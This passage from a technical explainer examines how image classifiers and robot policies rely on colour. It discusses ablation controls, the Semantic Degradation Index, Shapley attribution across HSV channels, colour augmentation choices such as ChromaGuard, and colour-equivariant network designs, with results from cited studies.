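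Retraining cannot show how much of the 6.5 points comes from reliance on colour and how much from confusion over unfamiliar images, because it reduces both. A control alteration can help if it changes the images about as much but leaves the channel intact. Shuffling the patches of an image leaves a visible grid along their edges, so Burgert and colleagues copied the grid lines onto unshuffled photographs as a control. With an eight-by-eight grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% with the patches shuffled. The lines accounted for much of the loss, but not all of it. The control is imperfect, however, because the lines also interrupt some outlines.

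A similar control is possible for hue. Replacing the hue of the burnt orange (200, 100, 50) with red gives (200, 50, 50), which is 50 units away in RGB. Adding 29 to each channel instead gives (229, 129, 79), which is about as far away but still has a hue of 20°. If accuracy falls by two points with this brightening and by 15 with the red hue, the size of the change explains little of the 15-point drop. The control isn't perfect, because photographs vary more in brightness than in overall hue, so training prepares a network better for brightening. Repeating the test with green and then blue as the constant hue would show how much of the drop is specific to red.

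Distance from the training images does not fully explain a drop in accuracy. In results from Singh and colleagues, greyscale versions of CIFAR-100 and STL-10, two collections of small photographs with 100 and ten labels, were about equally far from the originals, with Jensen-Shannon divergences of 0.07 and 0.06. Yet a ResNet-18 trained from scratch kept 51% of its accuracy on greyscale CIFAR-100 and 91% on greyscale STL-10.

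Retraining also has biases. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that Hooker and colleagues' procedure favours blurry importance maps. This bias may matter less when a researcher removes the same channel from every image than when a method removes different pixels from each one.

### Alterations that remove different amounts of information

Two drops in accuracy are also hard to compare, because one alteration may destroy more useful information than the other. Jiang and colleagues raise this objection to Burgert and colleagues' comparison of shape with texture, and propose the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) to measure the damage on a common scale.

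The calculation uses 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories and does not involve the networks under test. A program divides each image into 21 overlapping regions of different sizes and measures the patterns of fine and coarse detail in each colour channel. It then reduces these measurements to at most 15 numbers, chosen to best separate the categories in the unaltered images. The program applies the same steps to every altered image.

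Let z_i be the resulting description of image i, μ_k the average for category k, n_k the number of images in that category and μ the average for all images. The spread between categories and the spread within them are:

S_B = Σ n_k × ‖μ_k − μ‖²

S_W = Σ ‖z_i − μ_k‖², with each image compared with its own category's average

The ratio J = S_B / S_W is high when the categories form tight, widely separated groups. The index is the proportion of this ratio that an alteration destroys:

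SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_clean

If J falls from 4 to 3, for example, the SDI is 0.25.

Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly. They applied each at many strengths and plotted each network's remaining accuracy against the SDI. At similar SDI values, all five CNNs kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. This is evidence that they rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

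The matching is probably not the only reason for the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also changed both alterations. In a pilot test at one fixed strength each, without matching, the five CNNs kept less accuracy on average under blur (68.3%) than under distortion (72.3%). EfficientNet was the only exception. Gaussian blur also damages shape more than the bilateral filter that Burgert and colleagues used in their main test. They measured a correlation between the edges of the original and altered images of 0.58 for the blur and 0.86 for the filter. Calculating the SDI for shuffled patches and bilateral filtering would show how much the matching contributes.

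The index may also exaggerate some kinds of damage. The program chooses its 15 numbers from up to 512 components, using the same 800 photographs that it later alters. With so many components and so few images, it can separate the categories partly by accidental details, which almost any alteration would disturb. Fitting the scale on separate photographs would reduce this problem. Three other measures of separation showed broadly similar trends. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks, images and features they tested.

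Similarly, if removing value lowers accuracy by 45 points and removing hue lowers it by six, the network may rely more on value, or value may contain more information about the labels. Jiang and colleagues tested colour only by converting images to greyscale, at a single strength. All ten networks lost less accuracy from this than from blur or distortion, and the five CNNs kept 91.5% of their accuracy on average. But the matched comparison did not include greyscale conversion, so this does not show that the networks rely less on colour than on an equally informative amount of texture.

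A matched test for colour could reduce saturation and differences in brightness, each in steps, and compare accuracy at the same SDI. Jiang and colleagues did not test hue, saturation or value separately.

The SDI would need to be changed to suit hue shifts. A 120° shift only reorders the red, green and blue channels, so it destroys no information. But it moves the images' descriptions on a scale fitted to the original colours, so the SDI would usually rise as if information had been lost. Refitting the scale to the shifted images would give the original J and an SDI of zero, because the program measures each channel separately.

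### Channels that overlap and interact

Removing a channel may reduce accuracy only slightly because the other channels contain much of the same information. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* shows how much a greyscale photograph can reveal about colour. The researchers collected photographs of 708 kinds of object with a typical colour, such as bananas, and trained linear probes to predict that colour from vision encoders' activations. They tested each probe on kinds of object it had not trained on. For the encoder DINOv2-B, the probe predicted the right colour for 77.0% of objects when the photographs were in colour and 48.6% when they were in greyscale. Always choosing the most common colour would be right for about 14%.

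The greyscale result does not seem to come from traces of the original colours. When photographs of objects in unusual colours were converted to greyscale, probes could not recover the unusual colour but could still predict the typical one. The encoders therefore seem to connect an object's appearance with its usual colour, so part of the information in hue is also available without it.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes a standard remedy for unfamiliar images, which is to replace a feature with a random value that is plausible given all the other features. For hue, a program could choose colours that suit the greyscale photograph. The result would look natural, but a banana would usually turn yellow again, so the test would measure only the network's reliance on hue information that the rest of the image does not supply.

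*Colorful Image Colorization* (2016) used a program to recolour greyscale ImageNet photographs and gave the results to a VGG network. Accuracy rose most for labels including "green snake", "orange" and "goldfinch". The program had only the greyscale photographs, so it could not restore information about the original scene that greyscale had removed. Part of the accuracy lost in greyscale for these labels must therefore come from how the network uses colour or from the unfamiliar look of greyscale, not from missing information.

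Channels can also be informative only in combination. Suppose one product comes in dark red and light green packets, and another in light red and dark green ones, all equally common. Hue alone and value alone each give 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, but together they identify the product every time. A researcher who tested only single channels would wrongly conclude that hue and value were both useless.

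### An example with all combinations of channels

In a hypothetical task with ten equally common labels, a researcher trains a separate network for each combination of channels and tests it on images with the same channels.

| Channels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Hue | 25% |
| Saturation | 20% |
| Value | 70% |
| Hue and saturation | 35% |
| Hue and value | 78% |
| Saturation and value | 74% |
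| All three | 80% |

The three channels together add 70 points to the accuracy of guessing. There are three reasonable ways to state how much each one contributes:

| Measure | Hue | Saturation | Value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points added by the channel alone | 15 | 10 | 60 | 85 |
| Points lost by removing the channel from all three | 6 | 2 | 45 | 53 |
| Shapley value | 10.8 | 6.3 | 52.8 | 70 |

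The points added by single channels sum to more than 70 because information shared between channels is counted more than once. The points lost sum to less than 70 because, after each removal, the remaining channels still carry some of the same information.

The Shapley value is again an average over orders, here the six orders in which the researcher could add the channels. Hue comes first in two of them and adds 15 points each time. It adds 15 after saturation alone (from 20% to 35%) and 8 after value alone (from 70% to 78%). In the two orders where it comes last, it adds 6. The average is:

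(15 + 15 + 15 + 8 + 6 + 6) / 6 = 10.8

The Shapley values always sum to the total gain, here 70 before rounding, because the contributions in each order do.

Hue and saturation together add 25 points, exactly the sum of their separate gains, so there is no sign of overlap between them. Hue and value together add 68 points, but their separate gains sum to 75, which is an overlap of 7 points. Saturation and value overlap by 6 points. The Shapley calculation splits each overlap equally between the two channels.

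Each measure suits a different decision. The 15 points that hue adds alone are relevant to someone who can record only hue. The 6 points lost without hue are relevant to someone deciding whether to add it to a system that already records saturation and value. The Shapley value of 10.8 is hue's share when credit for the accuracy is divided among hue, saturation and value, and it does not predict the effect of adding or removing hue in any particular system.

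These numbers measure the information available in each combination of channels, since each combination has its own network. The same arithmetic can show how much a single trained network relies on each channel if the researcher removes channels from its input. However, the results then also include errors caused by unfamiliar images and the effects of any information that leaks between the HSV channels.

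### Averages that hide individual labels

Average accuracy can fall only slightly even when a network depends strongly on colour for some labels. If greyscale lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on 20 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels and has no effect on the others, average accuracy falls by only 1.2 points. Burgert and colleagues found that scrambling local shape reduced ResNet-50's accuracy more than greyscale did for 94.2% of the labels. For the other 58 labels, greyscale reduced accuracy by at least as much.

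"Goldfish" is a label that probably depends on colour. In *Guided Data Generation for Understanding Model Behavior*, Kıral, Aydın and Birbil (2025) generated images that a trained ResNet-50 would classify as goldfish. Their method changes an image in small, partly random steps, favouring changes that make the chosen label more likely. The resulting images consistently contained orange, which suggests that orange is an important cue. But these images show only one way of getting the label, and real goldfish photographs contain other possible cues, such as fins and scales. Kıral and colleagues therefore also tested the network on real goldfish photographs in greyscale and with altered colour channels.

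The wrong answers can also be informative. In *The Confusion is Real* (2026), researchers recoloured the autumn leaves green in three photographs of maples. A ResNet-50 then changed two of its answers from maple to oak, which often had green leaves in its training photographs. Three photographs are very few, but the changes to oak fit a reliance on leaf colour better than they fit general confusion.

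Results for single labels are noisy. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per label, so an accuracy of 74% for one label has a standard error of about √(0.74 × 0.26 / 50), or 6 percentage points. Among 1,000 labels, some will show a large drop by chance. A researcher who picks out the most affected labels should measure those labels' drops again on new photographs.

### Colour changes during training

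Two networks with the same design may differ only because one saw altered colours in training. Singh and colleagues trained ResNet-18s to recognise 102 kinds of flower in four ways:

| Training | Original colours | Greyscale | Wrong colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 92.0% | 16.9% | 9.7% |
| Starting from ImageNet weights | 97.4% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| The same, with random colour changes | 97.5% | 78.8% | 76.4% |
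| The same, with random channel orders too, then original colours | 97.2% | 85.4% | 96.2% |

The last three networks are about equally accurate in the original colours, but they lose from 12 to 33 points in greyscale. A drop of 33 points therefore does not measure how much the task needs colour, or how much a ResNet-18 must rely on it.

Unlike the other three, the last network also does better on images with wrong colours than on greyscale images. The wrong colours came from reordering the channels, which its training included, while fully greyscale images were probably less like its training images. The network may also still use contrasts between colours, which reordering preserves but greyscale conversion removes.

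Burgert and colleagues also warn that a pretrained network may resist an alteration because its training included a similar one. A researcher comparing two designs should train both with the same colour changes. If the networks were downloaded, the researcher should report their training settings with the scores.

### The same score with and without colour

A network that is as accurate on greyscale images as on colour ones may still use colour when it is present. Suppose a network recognises lemons by adding 2 to the "lemon" score for the shape and 3 for yellow. An ordinary lemon scores 5 for "lemon" and 0 for "lime". A grey lemon scores 2 and 0, so the network still labels it correctly. If green adds 3 to the "lime" score, a green lemon scores 2 for "lemon" and 3 for "lime", so the network labels it a lime. Colour affects this network's scores more than shape does, but its greyscale accuracy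 doesn't show this.

In an example with only two labels, softmax gives "lemon" a probability of 99.3% for a yellow fruit and 88.1% for a grey one. The predicted label is the same, but the lower probability shows that the change in colour affected the output. Researchers can therefore compare probabilities as well as labels, and test images whose colour and shape disagree.

CLIP may be a real example of a network that uses colour but loses little accuracy without it. It lost almost no accuracy in Burgert and colleagues' greyscale test, but according to *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026), a picture of a yellow eggplant shifts its predictions towards other yellow things, such as lemons. The tests used different tasks and perhaps different versions of CLIP, so the comparison is only suggestive.

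Gains and losses can also cancel out. *ColorBench* (2025) tested models on questions about images with and without colour. Removing colour lowered accuracy on most kinds of question, but most models did better without it on colour illusions and camouflaged objects, where colour had misled them. With the right mixture of questions, average accuracy would not change, which is another reason to count the changed answers.

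### Combining ablation with retraining

The table assumes the researcher has tuned the retrained network properly and repeated its training with several seeds. "Recovery" means the retrained network's accuracy on altered images reaches the original network's accuracy on unaltered ones.

| Original network on altered images | Retrained network on altered images | Conclusion supported |
|---|---|---|
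| Accuracy drops | Full recovery | The task does not need the channel. The original network relied on it or was confused by unfamiliar images, and a control alteration can help to tell which. |
| Accuracy drops | Partial recovery | The channel probably adds some information that the others lack. The recovered part of the drop came from reliance, unfamiliar images or both. |
| Accuracy drops | No recovery | The channel probably contains information that this design cannot get elsewhere, and the original network relied on it. |
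| No drop | Same accuracy | The task does not need the channel, but the original network may still use it when it is present. |
| No drop | Lower accuracy | The retraining probably went wrong, because the original network shows that the altered images contain enough information. |

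## Choosing which colour properties to vary during training

Colour augmentation randomly changes the hue, saturation or brightness of training images but keeps their labels, so training rewards the network for ignoring those changes. Choosing which properties to vary therefore means choosing which colour information the network should stop relying on. For example, if a program shifts the hues of lemon and lime photographs by random angles from the whole colour circle, some lemons become green and some limes become yellow while their labels stay the same, so the network has to use brightness and shape to tell them apart.

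The size of the shift also affects how well hue identifies an object. Suppose every lemon has a hue of 55° and every lime has a hue of 85°. Random shifts of less than 15° in either direction keep the two ranges separate, but larger shifts make them overlap, so some hues no longer identify the fruit. A shift of any size preserves the differences between hues within one image.

### Steps for choosing

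The choice depends on whether changing a property could change the correct answer for the task. For a robot told to pick up the red ball, hue matters but overall brightness does not, because the ball is still red in a dim room. A researcher can vary hue when training a network to recognise car models, because hue mostly reflects the buyer's choice of paint. The choice is harder for stained tissue, because its saturation depends on both the disease and the laboratory.

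The researcher then uses ablations and hue shifts to test what the existing network relies on. If changing the brightness hardly affects the results, varying it in training will help little. Training should vary the properties that change the network's output when the correct answer stays the same, over ranges that cover whatever the cameras and lights will produce in use.

After retraining, the researcher repeats the alterations to see whether they still reduce the network's accuracy. The new tests should also include objects that can be told apart only by colour, such as two balls of the same size and shape, because a network that has learned to ignore colour could otherwise appear successful.

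### Robots that stopped telling colours apart

In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) found this problem in vision-language-action models, which use camera images and a written instruction to control a robot arm. They trained one such model, SmolVLA, on three groups of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. They then used a search program to test 300 spotlight settings, varying the light's colour, intensity, height and beam width. The most harmful setting reduced the model's success rates on the three groups from 81%, 89% and 58% to zero.

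The researchers trained another SmolVLA with strong colour augmentation. They shifted hue by up to 180° in either direction, multiplied saturation by 0 to 4 and value by 0.2 to 3, and varied contrast and sharpness over smaller ranges. The spotlight had almost no effect on this model. On the first group of tasks, for example, it succeeded in 78.8% of attempts under the spotlight and 79.4% in normal light. However, the optimised spotlight did no more harm than random ones, which suggests the search had targeted the original model. A new search might have found a light that defeated the augmented model.

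The augmented model also did about as well on greyscale images as on colour ones, while the original model's success fell to 10% or less. Watanabe and colleagues take this as evidence that the augmented model ignored colour. The greyscale result alone isn't enough to establish that. The augmentation had included nearly grey images and the LIBERO tasks rarely depend on colour, so the model may still have used colour when it was present.

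Their experiments with a real arm are more convincing. In one task, the robot had to put a single red ball into a bin. In the other, it saw a red ball and a blue ball, and the instruction named one of them. The altered light came from a coloured spotlight. SmolVLA's success rates were:

| Properties varied in training | One ball, normal light | One ball, altered light | Two colours, normal light | Two colours, altered light |
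|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 0.0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| All five | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| All except hue | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |

With all five properties varied during training, the robot picked the right colour in 39 of the 80 normal-light trials with two balls and the wrong colour in 37, which is close to chance. The one-ball task did not reveal this problem. Keeping hue fixed, a method the researchers call ChromaGuard, eliminated the wrong choices in normal light. In altered light, the robot failed nine times with this method, and only two of those failures involved the wrong ball.

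Watanabe and colleagues froze SmolVLA's visual encoder, so training with the strong augmentation could not have degraded it, although they say it did. The colour information must have been lost in the later layers that turn the encoder's output into movements. A linear probe on the encoder would therefore have missed the problem.

ChromaGuard did not help a second model, π0.5, tell the balls apart. Without augmentation, that model chose the right ball 38 times and the wrong one 35 times in normal light. With ChromaGuard, the counts were 41 and 39. Watanabe and colleagues suspect the model's earlier training is the cause. Keeping hue fixed can preserve a model's use of colour but cannot create it, so it is worth testing whether a model relies on colour before choosing an augmentation.

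### What the ablations show about hue

The researchers also trained versions of SmolVLA that kept both hue and another property fixed. They tested each version in 40 trials per lighting condition on the two-colour task, compared with 80 for ChromaGuard.

| Properties kept fixed | Normal light | Altered light |
|---|---|---|
| Hue (ChromaGuard) | 95.0% | 88.8% |
| Hue and saturation | 92.5% | 87.5% |
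| Hue and contrast | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| Hue and sharpness | 97.5% | 62.5% |
| Hue and value | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Hue, with narrow ranges for saturation and value | 82.5% | 45.0% |

None of these versions picked up a ball of the wrong colour in normal light, so their failures there had other causes. Hue kept the red and blue balls distinct, and varying the other properties made the robot's movements more reliable. Varying value seems to matter most. Varying saturation as well made no measurable difference, since the gap between 87.5% and 88.8% could easily be due to chance.

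The narrow ranges, 0.8 to 1.2 for value and 0.5 to 1.5 for saturation, were the defaults in the training software. They gave only 45.0% success in altered light, so a researcher who uses the defaults may get little protection against a spotlight. Success was 15 points higher when value was fixed, but with 40 trials per version, that gap could be chance. In normal light, the fixed-value version had 67.5% success, compared with 78.8% without any augmentation, and this difference is also small enough to be chance.

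Comparing ChromaGuard with the version that varied all five properties gives the clearest evidence about hue, because the two differ only in whether they vary it. Varying hue turned reliable choices between red and blue into guesses. Saturation and value also help distinguish colours. Red and pink, for example, have similar hues and differ mainly in those two properties. Although ChromaGuard varies both, it still succeeded in 82.5% of trials with red and pink objects in normal light and 72.5% in altered light, compared with 65.0% and 20.0% without augmentation.

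This may be because the augmentation multiplies the saturation of the whole image by the same number, so pink usually remains paler than the red beside it. The model can still use this contrast even if absolute saturation is unreliable. The protection was incomplete, though, as all 11 of ChromaGuard's failures in altered light involved the wrong colour.

### Matching the variation to real light

Fixing hue completely is a simplification, because real lamps differ in colour. In self-supervised training, ordinary colour augmentation harms later tasks that depend on colour. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) proposes a compromise that changes image colours only in ways that follow the physics of light sources. The changes range roughly from the orange of candlelight to the blue of a clear sky, so a white wall may turn yellowish but never green or purple.

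Even a realistic colour change applied to the whole image does not reproduce how lighting changes shadows and highlights. *Physically-based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) tested a robot policy (the network that chooses the robot's movements) trained with ordinary colour augmentation. Under unfamiliar lighting, the robot often reached towards the object but consistently failed to pick it up and place it. The paper's method instead generates new versions of the training recordings under simulated lights.

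The camera may already remove much of the variation. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026), reducing the room light 11.5-fold changed the mean luma of the front camera's images by 3%. Four robot policies showed no detectable drop in success, but they never received darker images, so this is little evidence of their robustness. Automatic exposure helps less against a coloured spotlight that falls on part of the scene. Watanabe and colleagues left automatic exposure and white balance on, and their model without augmentation still failed every one-ball trial under the spotlight.

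When objects come in many colours and the instruction names one colour, a program can change the instruction along with the object's hue. *ReShoot* (2026) takes a recorded demonstration, changes the target cube to blue and rewrites the instruction to match. The network then sees more colours without learning that colour is irrelevant. In a test with the original instruction, the robot succeeded in 50% of 20 trials after this training and 70% without it. This difference could be due to chance.

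How much augmentation helps also depends on the task. *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026) estimates that varying the appearance of robot scenes raised success by 10 percentage points on average, but the effect ranged from a loss of 11.4 points to a gain of 48.3.

### Sharing filters across hues

Augmentation trains a network on examples of colour changes. Lengyel and colleagues instead built hue shifts into the network's operations. Their colour-equivariant networks detect the same pattern in several hues and retain information about its hue.

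A layer is equivariant to a change if changing its input rearranges its output in a predictable way. Ordinary convolution already has this property for position: when an object moves to the right, its pattern in the feature map moves to the right too. If T is a hue shift of the image and T′ is the corresponding rearrangement of the features, a layer Φ is equivariant when

Φ(T x) = T′ Φ(x)

If T′ changes nothing, the layer is invariant and its output contains no trace of the shift.

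Lengyel and colleagues usually used three hues, 120° apart. From a first-layer filter with weights (1, −1, 0) for red, green and blue, the network makes two more by rotating the weights to (0, 1, −1) and (−1, 0, 1). The table shows the three outputs for the burnt orange (200, 100, 50) and for the green produced by shifting its hue 120°.

| Pixel | (1, −1, 0) | (0, 1, −1) | (−1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
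| Burnt orange (200, 100, 50) | 100 | 50 | −150 |
| Green (50, 200, 100) | −150 | 100 | 50 |

The hue shift moved each output one place to the right, and the last one wrapped round to the start. Training adjusts only one set of weights, so whatever the filter learns from orange objects also applies to green and violet ones.

Later layers have to preserve this order. For n hues, leaving out the sums over positions and feature maps, the output at hue position k is

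out(k) = Σ w((r − k) mod n) × in(r)

where r runs over the input's hue positions. Each weight depends only on the difference between r and k, so moving all the inputs by one place moves all the outputs by one place.

At the end, the network can take the largest output over the hue positions. This gives 100 for both pixels in the table, so a 120° hue shift no longer changes the label. If the task needs the hue, the network can skip this pooling step and keep all three outputs.

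Lengyel and colleagues showed the difference by training networks to identify both the digit and its colour in images of coloured handwritten digits. Some combinations were rare in the 1,514 training images. An ordinary CNN reached 71.6% accuracy, and the equivariant network without pooling reached 91.4% because it could apply what it learned about a digit in one colour to the same digit in other colours. With pooling, accuracy was 29.4% because the network could no longer identify the colour.

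Pooling can also discard too much in natural images. *Variational Partial Group Convolutions for Input-Aware Partial Equivariance of Rotations and Color-Shifts* (2024) points out that a Barberton daisy looks like other flowers after a hue shift of about 60°, while a snapdragon remains distinctive. Its network therefore learns, for each image, what range of hue shifts to treat as equivalent.

### Accuracy and cost

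Lengyel and colleagues compared ordinary ResNet-18s with equivariant ones on photographs. The equivariant networks had about the same number of weights as the ordinary ones and pooled over the hues. In some of these, only the first two of the four stages were equivariant. The "shifted" columns give the average accuracy over hue shifts from −180° to 180°.

| Network | Flowers, original | Flowers, shifted | Cars, original | Cars, shifted | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, shifted |
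|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 13.4% | 76.5% | 55.6% | 69.7% | 54.7% |
| Two equivariant stages | 68.4% | 33.3% | 77.1% | 68.2% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| Four equivariant stages | 68.2% | 33.3% | 76.2% | 67.2% | 66.9% | 56.9% |
| Ordinary, with augmentation | 68.8% | 68.4% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 69.4% | 67.1% |
| Two equivariant stages, with augmentation | 71.7% | 71.4% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 69.4% | 68.7% |
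| Four equivariant stages, with augmentation | 74.2% | 73.9% | 79.8% | 79.8% | 65.6% | 64.5% |

Equivariance helped under hue shifts, but augmentation helped much more. On flowers, the accuracy of the equivariant network without augmentation peaked at shifts of −120°, 0° and 120°, the only ones it was built for, and fell between them. Augmentation removed these drops. Combining the two methods worked best on flowers, but on cars it did no better than augmentation alone.

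Processing several hues also takes more computation. An ordinary ResNet-18 needs 3.59 billion multiply-and-add operations per image, the version with two equivariant stages needs 7.37 billion, and the one with four needs 10.32 billion. The fully equivariant network also has fewer feature maps, which keeps the number of weights equal but may explain its lower accuracy on ImageNet.

### Shifting the image instead of the filters

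At angles other than multiples of 120°, vivid image colours have to be brought back into the valid RGB range. The rotated filters do not include this correction, so their outputs no longer shift exactly as the hue does.

Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024), in *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, avoid the problem by changing the image. Their four-hue network converts the image to HSL and makes copies with the hue shifted by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Every copy is valid, and shifting it back restores the original. Later layers then share weights across the copies as before. The mismatch between this network's expected and actual feature maps was more than a thousand times smaller than with rotated filters.

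The practical gain was much smaller. The researchers trained networks on computer-drawn shapes in half the colours and tested them on the other half. An ordinary network had an error rate of 51.25%, the version with four rotated filters had 0.60%, and the new one made no errors. With three hues, where no colour leaves the range, the two methods performed almost equally. On ImageNet, the error rate was 30.28% for the new network with three hues, 30.71% for rotated filters and 30.66% for an ordinary ResNet-18, each trained once.

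Working in HSL also allowed the researchers to make copies with different saturation or lightness. These scales have ends, however. Adding 0.3 to saturations of 0.8 and 0.9 would take both past the maximum of 1, so the software sets both to 1 and their difference disappears. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, bend each scale into a circle that rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. For a position p on a circle of length 2, one way to calculate the value is

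1 − |1 − (p mod 2)|

Adding 0.5 to a lightness of 0.8 gives a position of 1.3, which corresponds to a lightness of 0.7. The network keeps track of the position, so it can undo the shift. This makes the equivariance exact, but no lamp produces such a change. Brightening a real scene turns pale areas white instead of darkening them.

The choice of property had a large effect on the error rate for images of stained lymph nodes from a hospital that was not in the training set. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 28.9% of them. Equivariance to hue reduced the error rate only to 27.5%, while equivariance to saturation reduced it to 12.1%, compared with 16.1% for the 2024 method. Equivariance to both hue and saturation gave 21.0%. Equivariance to saturation helped most because saturation differed between the hospitals.

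When the researchers reduced the lightness of six photograph collections by 0.5, the 2024 method made fewer errors than the new networks with circular scales on four of them. On the unaltered photographs, the new networks with equivariance to saturation or lightness made more errors than an ordinary ResNet on five of the six collections. Training a ResNet-18 with four positions for one property used about 2.7 times as much memory as ordinary training. With four positions for each of the three properties, training used 32 times as much memory and ran at about a twelfth of the speed.

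### Building lightness changes into a robot policy

*Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the circular scale to lightness alone. Its robot policy, CARROT, compares eight positions on the lightness circle and takes the largest output at each place in the image. Changing the lightness of the whole image by one of the built-in steps therefore doesn't change the robot's movements, as long as no pixel reaches black or white. CARROT can still use hue and saturation, so it makes the same basic choice as ChromaGuard.

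The researchers tested CARROT on a real robot arm that had to move a red beanbag and wipe a red mark off a whiteboard. In normal light, CARROT and an ordinary policy each succeeded in 17 of 20 trials. When dimmer light came from the side, CARROT succeeded in 15 and the ordinary policy in 5.

In simulated scenes with altered lighting, CARROT succeeded in 70.2% of attempts, compared with 51.3% for an ordinary policy trained with random lightness changes. On photographs, by contrast, augmentation did better than equivariance. For the ordinary policy, the program made only one altered copy of each demonstration, with the same change in every frame, while ChromaGuard's training sampled random changes over wide ranges. More varied augmentation might therefore have narrowed CARROT's lead.

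CARROT takes about 9% longer than the ordinary policy to process each input. It has no built-in protection against changes in the colour of the light, and the researchers did not test it under the coloured spotlights that made SmolVLA fail.
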